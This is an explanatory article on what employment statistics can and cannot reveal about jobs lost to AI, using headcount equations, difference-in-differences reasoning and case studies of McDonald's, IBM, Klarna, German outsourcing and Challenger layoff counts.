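# What Employment Data Can and Cannot Show About Jobs Lost to AI

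## What a headcount measures and what displacement means

Employment statistics record how many people work, for whom, and in what kind of business. Economists have long used them to study how new machines affect jobs and, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, how artificial intelligence does. A headcount is the number of people on an employer's own payroll at a given date, whatever their hours. Displacement means that a machine or program now does work that people used to do, whether the employer laid those people off or never hired their successors. An employer can get its headcount directly from its payroll, but anyone measuring displacement has to estimate it, because a headcount doesn't show why it changed.

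Take an invented company whose payroll falls from 1,000 people to 800 over a year in which it also starts to use AI. How many of the 200 jobs did AI take? The natural place to look is the record of who came and went, which always obeys the same equation:

change in headcount = hires − quits − layoffs + workers transferred in − workers transferred out

Quits here include retirements and deaths. Suppose the company hired 40 people, lost 130 to quits, laid off 60, took in no transfers, and transferred 50 people to another employer. The change in headcount is then 40 − 130 − 60 + 0 − 50 = −200.

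The payroll department would file the same five numbers in each of three quite different cases. In the first, the company lost a large customer, laid off 60 people, left 90 of the 130 vacated posts empty, and transferred its 50 cleaners and technicians to a contractor, who pays them to do the same work in the same building. AI took no jobs. The second case is the same except that a chatbot now answers the customers' questions that 30 of the 60 people laid off used to answer, so AI took 30 jobs. In the third, the customer never left and the company is as busy as before, because programs do the work of the 60 people laid off and the 90 not replaced, and the contractor has since replaced the 50 with software. AI took all 200 jobs. The equation is true by definition for every company in every year, so it cannot show why any of the flows occurred.

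### What the counts include

A headcount can be taken by establishment, firm, industry or occupation, and the choice affects what it shows. The *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* (2024), a Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook chapter, distinguishes establishments from firms. An establishment is usually a single place of work, such as a store, a factory or a farm, and a firm is the business that owns one or more of them. Statisticians give each establishment an industry code for its main activity, so a firm with a factory and a chain of shops appears in two industries. Occupation describes the work a person does, so an accountant at a hospital is an accountant by occupation but works in the health care industry. If the hospital closes its accounts office and buys the service from an accounting firm, health care loses a job, accounting services gain one, and the country has as many accountants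 as before.

Whether a transfer changes the headcount also depends on the unit. When a worker moves between two branches of a firm, one branch records a loss and the other a gain, but the firm's total stays the same. A transfer changes the firm's headcount only if it moves workers into or out of the firm, as when the firm sells a division or an outlet.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* sets out the rules for its monthly survey of job openings and turnover. Employment means everyone on the payroll who worked or received pay during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Part-time and full-time workers count equally. Staffing agency workers and contractors do not count at the site where they work, because their own employer reports them. A receptionist who moves to a staffing agency's payroll therefore drops out of the company's headcount even if the job stays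 the same. Neither the headcount nor the count of departures identifies changes caused by technology. "Layoffs and discharges" includes people whose positions the employer eliminated, people fired for cause, seasonal workers at the end of the season, and staff who lost their jobs in a merger.

Most of the American evidence comes from four sources. The payroll survey asks roughly 121,000 businesses and government agencies each month how many nonfarm jobs are on their payrolls. The household survey asks roughly 60,000 households who is working, so it counts people rather than jobs, and it includes farm workers and the self-employed. Quarterly unemployment-insurance records count the jobs at employers the insurance system covers, which make up more than 95 percent of US employment, but they are published with a lag of about five months. Private payroll data count the people employed by one payroll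 company's clients. The most important such dataset for AI research comes from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million workers at over 500,000 employers.

These counts can disagree even when no one has made a mistake. The payroll survey counts someone with two jobs twice, while the household survey counts them once. Someone who loses a staff job and goes freelance disappears from the payroll survey and the insurance records but still counts as employed in the household survey. Both surveys can also miss small changes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, a monthly change must reach about 136,000 jobs in the payroll survey, or 600,000 people in the household survey, to be statistically significant at the 90 percent level. If a technology removed 50,000 jobs in a single month, neither survey could reliably distinguish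 that loss from sampling error.

ADP's records cover about as many workers as the payroll survey's sample and yield a count every week, but they come only from companies that chose to buy ADP's services. Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab that helps ADP produce its monthly employment report, writes in *How representative is ADP employment data?* that these clients tend to grow faster than other employers and that ADP reweights its figures by industry, state and size of employer to match the insurance records. ADP's Richardson and Decker (2026) report in *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* that since January 2026 the company has updated its correction for growth with each quarterly release of those records. These adjustments correct the national total, but they are less help to a researcher who wants to count only programmers under 26, because the published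 insurance records don't break jobs down by age or occupation.

### Four meanings of a lost job

News reports and research papers alike use "jobs lost to AI" for several different quantities.

The most abstract measure is the number of tasks automated. A job consists of many tasks, and a program can take over some of them while the person stays employed. A support agent who no longer types up notes after each call has lost a task, and may take more calls instead. AI exposure scores, which rate how far an occupation's tasks could be done with AI, belong in this category and do not measure job loss.

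Layoffs are easier to count, since they happen on a date and to named people. But a layoff can be related to AI without being displacement. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from an economics institute at Stanford University, says that some recent layoffs may reflect automation, while others appear to free up cash for AI investment or reverse over-hiring during the pandemic. If a company lays off 50 people to pay for data centers, it has in a sense cut those jobs because of AI, even though no program does their work.

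Hires never made are the hardest to see. In the invented company, 130 people quit and 40 joined, and the 90 who might have joined appear nowhere, not even as unfilled vacancies. The official definition of a job opening requires a specific position, a possible start within 30 days and active recruiting from outside, so a post that a manager decides not to advertise does not count as one. Yet AI may affect hiring first. The SIEPR brief notes that human resources executives see its impact more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. The people who lose out are mostly from outside the company, often applicants who have just left school or college.

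The net employment effect is the number of jobs a technology eliminates minus the number it creates, in the same firm or elsewhere. This is what most people want to know when they ask whether AI is destroying jobs, but it is the hardest effect to measure with firm-level evidence. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that spend less on labor and more on AI, describes its findings as "micro-level substitution patterns not aggregate labor market outcomes". Its data would look the same even if demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems were growing faster than AI replaces labor. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that most studies examine job loss and the transformation of work, and few assess job creation.

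Part of that imbalance comes from timing. Existing employers report their cuts at once, while jobs at new firms reach the statistics late. The payroll survey's sample cannot take in new firms immediately, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics fills the gap with a statistical estimate. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) looks at the spread of computers to see how much jobs at new firms matter. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year as employers added an average of 2.78 million US jobs a year, while firms aged one to five lost 0.44 million on net and older firms 0.52 million. A firm in its first year has no earlier jobs to lose, which exaggerates the contrast. The share of jobs that lasted is more informative. Each cohort of new firms kept about 80 percent of its initial employment after five years, and by 1998 firms that had started in 1978 or later held 42 percent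 of all payroll jobs.

To see whether computers caused any of this, Esposito and Zhang compared industries by how exposed their occupations were to the automation patents of the 1980s. By 1982, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost jobs at its existing firms, relative to the average industry, equal to 4.95 percent of its 1978 employment. The standard error is 1.84, so the loss is fairly well established. The matching gain at newer firms, 5.94 percent by 1998, has a standard error of 7.17 and could easily be zero. Data from 1982 could have shown the losses but not whether gains would follow.

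### Why the total can have either sign

Technology affects the number of jobs through three channels. Machines replace labor in some tasks. Lower costs lead customers to buy more, which takes more labor. And new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo made this framework standard in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They call the first channel a displacement effect and the third a reinstatement effect. They argue that automation on its own always reduces labor's share of the value produced, and may reduce the demand for labor even as it raises productivity.

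A little arithmetic shows how the channels combine. An insurance office has 100 clerks who process claims. Software takes over a share *a* of the work, cheaper processing brings in a proportion *g* more claims, and *n* people start doing work that did not exist before, such as checking the software's decisions. Then

staff needed = 100 × (1 − *a*) × (1 + *g*) + *n*

With 30 percent of the work automated, the old volume of claims needs 70 clerks instead of 100. If claims grow by 20 percent, the office needs 84 clerks, and 10 people in new tasks bring the total to 94, a net loss of 6. If claims grow by 50 percent, the total is 115, a net gain of 15. The amount of automation is the same in both cases. Headcount stays at 100 if claims grow by about 29 percent.

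How much claims grow depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. For a given amount of work taken over, software that saves little money is therefore worse for employment than software that saves a lot. If the software costs nearly as much as the clerks, it still displaces 30 of them, but the price barely falls, almost no new business arrives, and the office ends up with about 80 people. If it costs next to nothing, it displaces the same 30 but leaves much more room for the price to fall.

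The extra demand may also arise in another industry. Households that pay less for insurance can spend the difference in restaurants, which may then hire more cooks. The insurer's headcount does not include those cooks, because they work for another employer, under another industry code and perhaps in another state. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also allow that falling prices can raise employment in the sector that automates or in other sectors.

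Historical evidence is mixed on whether technology raises or lowers employment overall. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten US workers in 2018 had a job title unknown in 1940. This is good evidence that new kinds of work appear on a large scale, although a new title does not prove that a technology created the job. By contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo decomposed industry data for the decades before their article and attributed the slower growth of employment to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

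Displacement also depends on how quickly AI improves. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately cuts hired hours by 4.6 percent, because producers need time to expand. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. These are simulations, and their results depend on how long expansion takes; if producers can expand instantly, the model has no aggregate displacement.

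### The headcount nobody observes

The question about the 200 jobs is really a question about a company that does not exist: the same company, in the same year, without AI. Economists call its headcount the counterfactual, and the answer is a subtraction:

jobs lost to AI = counterfactual headcount − actual headcount

Suppose a company goes from 1,000 employees to 800 in a year. The number of jobs it lost to AI depends on how many employees it would have had without AI. If it would have shrunk to 800 anyway, AI eliminated no jobs, and if it would have had 830 employees, AI eliminated 30. If it would have grown to 1,050, AI eliminated 250 jobs, more than the whole fall in headcount. If it would have shrunk to 780, AI added 20 jobs. Attributing exactly 200 lost jobs to AI assumes that the headcount would otherwise have stayed at 1,000.

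Many other things usually change while a new technology spreads. A confounder is one that affects employment at the same time, or in the same places, as the technology. A review of the early research from Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists several that could be correlated with AI exposure across occupations: over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Interest rates are another confounder. The Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. If the occupations that use AI most are also the ones that over-hired most in 2021, their employment will fall further than others' even without AI.

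The standard remedy is a comparison group. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, neighboring Pennsylvania left its own at $4.25 an hour, and Card and Krueger, in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, tracked fast-food restaurants in both states. Employment at the New Jersey restaurants rose by 13 percent relative to the Pennsylvania ones. A count in New Jersey alone would have mixed the effect of the law with everything else that happened to the region's economy that year. Economists call the method difference-in-differences, and at its simplest it needs four numbers. Here they are average headcounts, again invented, for companies that adopted AI and companies that did not:

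| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| Did not adopt | 600 | 430 | −170 |

The companies without AI lost 170 people on average, so the method assumes that the adopters would also have lost 170 without AI. Their counterfactual headcount is 1,000 − 170 = 830, and the estimated effect of AI is −200 − (−170) = −30. The two groups can start at different sizes, but the method requires parallel trends, meaning that the average change would have been the same in both groups without the technology (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*).

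Researchers cannot test that assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened to adopters if they had not adopted. They look for indirect evidence instead. If the two groups' headcounts were already drifting apart before AI arrived, which is called a pre-trend, the comparison is suspect. If they moved together for years, the comparison is more credible, though something other than AI could still have affected one group at the moment of adoption. Companies may also choose whether to adopt for reasons connected with their headcount. A struggling firm might buy AI to cut costs when it would have shrunk faster than its rivals anyway, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute those extra job losses to AI. The estimate could also understate the jobs lost to AI if thriving firms adopt because they have money to experiment.

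The result also depends on whether losses are measured in people or in percent. The non-adopters shrank by 28 percent. If the adopters had shrunk at the same rate, their counterfactual would fall to about 717, and AI would appear to have saved 83 jobs instead of eliminating 30. Both calculations are correct, but one assumes equal losses in people and the other assumes equal losses in percent. When the groups differ in size, at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that parallel trends on one scale do not guarantee parallel trends on another.

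Weighting raises a similar problem, as their worked example with real data shows. They compared deaths among US adults in counties whose states expanded public health insurance in 2014 with deaths in counties whose states did not. When every county counted equally, the expansion was associated with 0.1 more deaths per 100,000 adults. When counties were weighted by population, it was associated with 2.6 fewer. The first figure describes the average county and the second the average adult. Studies of AI must likewise choose between the average firm and the average worker, and large firms adopt AI more often than small ones.

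The design has two further requirements that are hard to meet with AI. First, companies must not act on the technology before the "before" date. If a company freezes hiring a year before buying any AI because it expects to use it, its starting figure is already lower and the estimate comes out too small. Second, the adopters' AI must not affect the comparison group. Suppose that 20 of the 170 jobs lost at the non-adopters disappeared because adopters won their customers. Without AI, the non-adopters would have lost only 150 jobs, so the adopters' counterfactual is 850 and the true effect on them is 50 jobs. AI also eliminated 20 jobs at competitors, which the method treats as unaffected.

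The best-known AI study of this type uses the same sort of counterfactual. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP records through June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread, economy-wide displacement. They did find that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had changed at the same rate as that of their peers in less exposed occupations. This does not mean that their employment fell by 19 percent. If the peers' employment had grown by 10 percent, for instance, a 19 percent gap would mean a decline of about 11 percent. The gap can be attributed to AI only if the less exposed group is a fair guide to what would have happened without AI. In an August 2026 note (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), the researchers wrote that estimates which account for firms' overall hiring had become more sensitive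 to how they were specified, and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

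## Company headcounts: franchising, outsourcing, spin-offs and offshoring

Transferring a worker to another employer lowers a company's headcount as much as laying one off. Most companies transfer few people in most years, but a company that sells part of its business can lose more people this way than through quits and layoffs combined, while the work carries on as before. Annual reports usually contain only one year-end headcount for the whole company, so a reader who wants to know what effect technology had has to work out how much of the change came from transfers, quits and layoffs.

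### Refranchising at McDonald's

McDonald's reported about 375,000 employees worldwide at the end of 2016, about 235,000 a year later and over 150,000 at the end of 2025, according to its annual reports to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (*Form 10-K* for 2016, 2017 and 2025). Over the same years, many McDonald's restaurants installed touchscreen kiosks, where customers order without a cashier. The headcount fell by about 60 percent as kiosks spread, which makes automation look like the cause.

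Most of the fall in McDonald's headcount comes from refranchising, which is the sale of company-run restaurants to franchisees. A franchisee is a separate business that uses the brand and pays McDonald's rent and a share of its sales. McDonald's counts as employees only the people in its offices and in the restaurants it runs itself. When it sells a restaurant, the same crew can go on serving the same customers, but they leave the company's headcount on the day of the sale.

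McDonald's did this on a large scale in 2017. The table shows its reported staff numbers alongside the restaurant counts from its *Form 8-K* (2018), which contains its 2017 results, and its *Supplemental Information* for the first quarter of 2026. The last column divides all employees, including office staff, by the number of restaurants the company ran.

| End of year | Reported employees | Company-run restaurants | All restaurants | Employees per company-run restaurant |
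|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 375,000 | 5,669 | 36,899 | 66 |
| 2017 | 235,000 | 3,133 | 37,241 | 75 |
| 2025 | over 150,000 | about 2,030 (March 2026) | 45,356 | about 74 |

In 2017 the number of restaurants McDonald's ran itself fell by 2,536, while the number run by franchisees and licensees rose by 2,878, so the chain grew by 342 restaurants. Most of this shift came from one deal, in which McDonald's sold its businesses in China and Hong Kong, with more than 1,750 company-run restaurants, and kept a 20 percent stake. McDonald's (2017) announced that with this sale it had refranchised 4,000 restaurants, more than a year ahead of schedule.

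Refranchising alone predicts a bigger fall in McDonald's staff than the one that happened. In 2016 the company had 66 employees per company-run restaurant. At that ratio, the 3,133 restaurants it still ran in 2017 would have had about 207,000 employees, but McDonald's reported 235,000. The ratio also predicts too few employees for 2025, at about 134,000. It is a crude measure, because office staff don't leave with a restaurant and crews vary between countries. But the headcount fell by 140,000 in 2017, or about 55 for each restaurant given up, which is a believable size for a crew.

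Some office jobs at McDonald's probably did disappear. The company's overhead costs fell by $153 million in 2017, which it attributed mainly to lower employee-related costs. Lower bonuses and share awards accounted for $82 million of the fall. If the remaining $71 million had all been salaries of $70,000, it would have paid for about 1,000 people, less than 1% of those who left the company's headcount.

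McDonald's headcount cannot show whether kiosks replaced workers. The renovation program that included the kiosks was meant to reach about half of US restaurants by the end of 2018, after nearly 4,000 conversions that year, so most had not been converted when the headcount fell furthest. Franchisees also run about 95 percent of restaurants today, and if kiosks shrank their crews, the loss would be on their payrolls and not in McDonald's headcount. McDonald's counts a part-timer as one employee, so cutting a cashier's week from 25 hours to 20 does not change the headcount. Finally, the number of transactions at restaurants open for at least 13 months rose by 1.9 percent in 2017, which would have required more work even as each order took less.

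The most useful headcount for a franchised company covers the whole chain, including franchisees' staff. In its annual report for 2013, McDonald's estimated that 1.8 million people worked in its roughly 35,000 company-owned and franchised restaurants. For 2025 it reported over two million people in franchised restaurants, besides its own staff, so employment under the brand grew by roughly a fifth. Staff per restaurant seems to have fallen from about 51 to 47, but the totals are too rough to attribute the difference to kiosks. The decline disappears if franchisees employed 2.2 million people rather than 2.0 million, which "over two million" allows. The mix of countries also changed. Between the end of 2016 and March 2026, the number of McDonald's restaurants in China rose from 2,391 to 7,962, while the US total fell slightly.

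Revenue per employee, often taken as a sign of automation, would have been even more misleading. McDonald's revenue fell by 7 percent in 2017 and its headcount by 37 percent, so its revenue per employee rose by 48 percent. The company collects rent and royalties from franchised restaurants but does not include their workers in its headcount. Sales across all restaurants, both company-run and franchised, rose by 7 percent.

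### Outsourcing to a contractor in the same country

Domestic outsourcing, in which a company pays another firm in the same country for work its own employees used to do, often leaves no trace, unlike refranchising, which shows up in the count of restaurants. Suppose a bank employs 20 people in its cafeteria and then hires a catering firm to run it. The bank's headcount falls by 20 whether the caterer hires those people or the bank lays them off and the caterer brings its own staff. The bank now records a payment to a supplier instead of wages, and it has no duty to announce the change.

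Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, detected outsourcing in Germany using social security records from 1975 to 2009. The records identify every covered worker and establishment, and give each worker's occupation and pay and each establishment's industry. Goldschmidt and Schmieder looked for groups of people who worked together at one establishment in one year and were together at another the next.

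A group of workers can move together from one employer to another for many reasons, so the study set conditions to rule out causes other than outsourcing. The group had to contain at least ten people, since a smaller group could have moved by chance. The old employer had to have had at least 50 employees, stay open and keep at least half of them, which excluded closures and collapses. The group had to make up less than 30 percent of the old employer's staff, which excluded companies splitting apart. The new employer had to sell food, cleaning, security or logistics services to other firms, and the old employer could not be in that business. If the new establishment had only just appeared in the records, the group also had to make up at least 65 percent of its staff.

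About 1,000 moves met the criteria, with 60 to 80 a year from the mid-1990s. In a typical case, the carmaker Daimler moved several of its cafeterias into a separate subsidiary in 2005 and later sold parts of it to service companies, while most of the staff stayed in the same kitchens. Goldschmidt and Schmieder also checked that the old employers did not hire replacements. Those employers' headcount in the outsourced occupation dropped sharply and stayed down, while the rest of their workforce barely changed.

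To estimate how outsourcing affected workers, the researchers matched each outsourced worker with one in the same industry and occupation whose job stayed in-house and who had similar tenure, employer size and earlier pay. The two groups' wages rose together until the move. Ten years later, the outsourced workers earned about 10 percent less than the others, and those who stayed with the contractor earned about 15 percent less. Days worked per year and the share working full time hardly differed between the groups. After three years, 77 percent of outsourced workers were still in the same job, against 85 percent of the others. The old employers' headcounts showed these jobs as lost, but the main effect on the workers was lower pay.

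The most likely reason for the pay cut is that large employers pay above the going rate even for low-paid work. Goldschmidt and Schmieder used data on people who changed jobs to estimate how much each establishment pays compared with others employing the same kind of worker. Establishments that paid their other staff 10 percent more also paid their cooks, cleaners, guards and drivers about 8 percent more. Outsourced workers lost a premium of about 10 percent, which accounts for the whole fall in their wages. A company can therefore save a lot of money by moving jobs off its payroll, even if it automates nothing.

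The 1,000 moves are a small part of all outsourcing, but the records also show a wider trend. In 1975, 82 percent of German retail establishments with more than 100 workers employed at least one cleaner. By 2009, about 20 percent did. Over roughly the same period, the share of cleaners who worked for cleaning firms rose from about 10 percent to almost 40 percent, while the number of people in cleaning, security and logistics jobs stayed roughly constant. Someone looking only at retailers' headcounts would have concluded that cleaning jobs were disappearing.

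The study has two limits that matter for AI. It follows groups of workers who moved together, so it misses people who were laid off, and may well have become unemployed, while the contractor hired others. Goldschmidt and Schmieder also chose cleaning, food, security and logistics partly because the tasks had changed little. Accountants and telephone operators were moving to contractors too, but their numbers were falling, and new technology may have changed their jobs. These office occupations are closer to the work that AI now does. A company can send some of this work to a contractor and automate the rest in the same year, and even a careful record of who moved where won't fully separate the effects of outsourcing and automation.

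### Agency workers and independent contractors

Temporary work agencies and cleaning, security and logistics contractors employed about 2 percent of West German workers in 1975 and almost 8 percent in 2008. Agencies alone employed about 2.5 percent in 2008. In Goldschmidt and Schmieder's data, when a group of employees moved to an agency, their wages eventually fell by around 16 percent, more than when a group moved to another type of contractor.

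Agency workers count toward the agency's payroll and industry, so the headcount of the company that uses them can understate or overstate the jobs lost to automation. Suppose a warehouse has 300 employees and 100 agency workers. If it installs sorting machines and ends the agency contract, machines have displaced 100 people but the headcount is still 300. If it instead lets 50 employees leave and replaces them with agency workers, the headcount falls to 250 although no machine has displaced anyone. Employers often use agency workers because they can let them go quickly, so displacement may start with people the company's headcount never included.

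Independent contractors are even harder to trace because they invoice for their work and are not on any company's payroll. When a freelance translator loses clients to software, the clients' headcounts do not fall because they never included the translator.

### Spin-offs and mergers

In a spin-off, a company turns a division into a separate company and gives shares in it to its own shareholders. On November 3, 2021, IBM spun off its managed infrastructure unit, which ran computer systems for other businesses, as Kyndryl, and gave IBM shareholders 80.1 percent of the new company (IBM 2021). IBM's headcount no longer included Kyndryl's employees from that day, though they kept their jobs.

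Kyndryl, the business that IBM spun off, had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2021, while the rest of IBM had $60.5 billion in 2022. IBM's staff totals for the end of 2020 and the end of 2021 therefore describe two different companies, and the change between them is almost no guide to the effects of technology. The spin-off also affected IBM's revenue. IBM reported growth of 12 percent for 2022 at constant exchange rates, but about four of those points came from additional sales to Kyndryl, because supplies that had been internal now counted as revenue. Kyndryl's own revenue had shrunk by 5 percent in 2020 and 4 percent in 2021, so IBM had also shed a business that was holding its growth down. Any change in revenue per employee across the spin-off would therefore reflect the split as well as any gain from software.

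A merger can raise a company's reported headcount even when jobs are lost. If a company with 10,000 employees buys one with 4,000 and then cuts 1,000 duplicate jobs, it reports 13,000 employees, a gain of 3,000. An acquisition can also hide jobs lost to automation. Researchers can avoid this by adding the two companies' earlier headcounts together before measuring the change.

### Offshoring

Offshoring moves work to another country, either to a company's staff there or to a foreign contractor. Suppose a US company has 100 support agents in Ohio. It introduces a chatbot that handles 30 percent of the questions, closes the Ohio office and has 70 people in the Philippines answer the rest. The chatbot has displaced 30 people. If the 70 work for the company's subsidiary, its worldwide headcount falls by 30, which matches the number displaced by the chatbot. If they work for a contractor, the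 headcount falls by 100. American employment falls by 100 in both cases, and if the company attributed the whole closure to AI, it would overstate AI's effect by 70 jobs.

A company's worldwide headcount can also hide job losses in its home country, since hiring elsewhere can offset them. About 70 percent of McDonald's own 150,000 employees work outside the United States, which leaves roughly 45,000 inside it. The US number could fall while the total stayed level.

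It is unclear how often companies blame AI for cutting jobs that they actually moved elsewhere. ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI* briefly mentions research suggesting that employers often refill jobs lost to AI with workers abroad or at lower pay, but it gives no figures.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, reported 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive's account of its filing for a stock market listing. Klarna attributed the fall to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount" and to its use of AI. It reported that headcount at the end of 2025 was 49 percent lower than three years earlier, which works out to about 2,820 people.

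Did AI take those 2,700 jobs? The way people left is fairly clear. Fortune (2024) carried an interview in which the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier and that the fall since then was mostly attrition, meaning people who left of their own accord. He later put attrition at about 20 percent a year, as Fortune (2026) reported, because employees stay for five years on average. It is easy to work out what would happen to a company that lost a fifth of its staff every year and replaced none of them:

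| End of year | Klarna's full-time staff | 20 percent leave each year, nobody hired |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | 5,527 |
| 2023 | 4,352 | 4,422 |
| 2024 | 3,422 | 3,537 |
| 2025 | about 2,820 | 2,830 |

The match is close enough that attrition without replacement could account for nearly all of the decline. That would explain how the staff left, but any jobs lost to AI would be among the posts Klarna decided not to fill, and companies leave posts empty for many reasons. At 20 percent attrition, Klarna would have had to hire about 1,100 people in 2023 to keep its headcount constant.

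The dates weaken the AI explanation for part of the fall. Klarna launched its customer service chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, in early 2024. By then its headcount had fallen by 1,175, which was 43 percent of the three-year decline. Other AI tools may have contributed to the fall in 2023, but Klarna also wanted to become profitable, which it did in 2024, and that gave it a reason to stop hiring even without them. Klarna also sold its Checkout business in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and any staff who transferred with the business dropped out of Klarna's headcount.

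Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents, and later raised the figure to 800. If all those agents had been on Klarna's payroll, the chatbot would account for at most 26 to 30 percent of the fall in the company's headcount. If they worked for outside call centers, it would account for none of the fall, and its effect would appear in the contractors' headcounts. Investors seem to have considered the effect on contractors, since heise online's *Because of AI* reports that Klarna's announcement sent down the shares of Teleperformance, the world's largest call center operator. The drop in share price is weak evidence about who employed Klarna's agents, but it is a reminder that AI can remove jobs from a company other than the one that adopts it.

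Klarna's costs don't settle the matter. Over the three years, its revenue grew by 104 percent and its headcount fell by 49 percent, but its operating expenses fell by only 8 percent. Part of the reason is higher pay. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that average pay rose by nearly 60 percent, which would mean the wage bill fell by only about 18 percent. Some of that rise may have come from lower-paid people leaving, which increases the average even if nobody gets a raise. The remaining expenses could include contractors, software, marketing or anything else a company buys.

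How much of Klarna's decline is due to AI therefore depends on how many people it would have employed without AI. It might have hired to keep up with its customers, in which case the number of jobs lost to AI could exceed 2,700, since revenue grew. Or it might have grown with the same staff, as payment companies often can, because a second million transactions rarely needs as many people as the first. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 and no layoffs. At 20 percent attrition with no hiring, 3,000 people would become 1,920 in two years and about 1,230 in four, so ending the decade just under 2,000 would mean refilling many of the vacated posts.

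### Checks a reader can make

A company's reported headcount is best compared with the number of people who work under its name or in its former divisions, as far as they can be found. For McDonald's that means adding the franchisees' employees, and for IBM it means adding Kyndryl's. It also helps to check how each company defines its headcount. Klarna's filing counts full-time employees, while McDonald's counts people, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

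The next thing to check is what the company pays other firms. If wages fall by $10 million and spending on outside services rises by $8 million, most of the work has probably moved rather than disappeared. Spending may rise by less than wages fall even without automation, because contractors may pay less, as the German wages show. The increase may also consist of software subscriptions, so the notes to the accounts matter more than the total.

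Revenue helps to distinguish a company that needs fewer people from one that has less work, provided the business has not changed. For McDonald's in 2017, sales at all its restaurants, including franchises, were a better guide than the company's revenue. IBM's growth in 2022 has to be measured without its sales to Kyndryl, which it had spun off. Where a company publishes hours worked, they are a better measure than headcount because they can show shorter shifts that a headcount misses. Hours are often reported as full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one.

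The most reliable check requires linked records that follow workers from one employer to the next, as Goldschmidt and Schmieder's did. These records can show whether people who left one payroll soon appeared on another, doing the same job. Outsiders can rarely consult them for a single company, but can look for research that uses them. The records cannot trace people a company never hired, and any jobs that AI took at Klarna would mostly have been lost that way.

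## Layoff announcements and surveys of employers

Employers usually give a reason when they announce layoffs, which headcount data don't include. The best-known American count of these reasons comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find other jobs. From 2023 to November 2026, it recorded 214,218 job cuts for which employers cited AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). How well this total measures displacement depends on which job cuts the firm counts and how it categorizes them.

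### How Challenger compiles its count

Challenger's researchers work from public statements and government filings, the trade publication HR Dive reported in 2025. The most useful filings are notices under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. The Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning of a plant closing or mass layoff affecting at least 50 jobs at one site. Some states have stricter versions. Each notice gives the location, the number of workers affected and the date. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, found notices covering more than 4,000 workers for that month, including 1,095 at Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream in Bakersfield, California, and 803 in Laurel, Maryland.

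Public statements are vaguer than filed notices. A company may announce only the percentage of jobs it plans to cut, or a target for several years ahead. Small employers, and large ones that let a few people go at a time, often make no announcement and file no notice, so counts based on these sources are likely to miss their layoffs.

Challenger then gives each cut a reason. The *Challenger Report May 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists 38,579 cuts under artificial intelligence, 16,587 under market and economic conditions, 14,546 under closings and 9,942 under restructuring, with smaller numbers under eleven other headings. The headings add up to 97,006, the month's total, so each cut appears only once. But a company can lose customers, restructure and buy AI software in the same quarter. If all three contribute to a cut, the table shows only one of them.

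Two cases from July show how Challenger, Gray & Christmas decides which job cuts to attribute to AI. Visa announced a 7 percent reduction as part of an efficiency push in which it said AI would reshape work, and Challenger filed the cuts under AI on the basis of that statement. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing its members, and hospital leaders called that misleading. The *Challenger Report* (2026) for July explains that the firm filed these posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because the hospital had not made clear what the software was. Montefiore is nevertheless the stronger case of displacement, because it eliminated specific jobs after adopting a specific program.

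### The figures for 2026

Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21 percent of all the cuts they announced. They cited it for 54,836 in all of 2025 and about 17,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined. The monthly figures are erratic. In the table below, the AI figures for June and for August and September come from subtracting one of Challenger's running totals from the next.

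| 2026 | Announced cuts | AI cited | Share citing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

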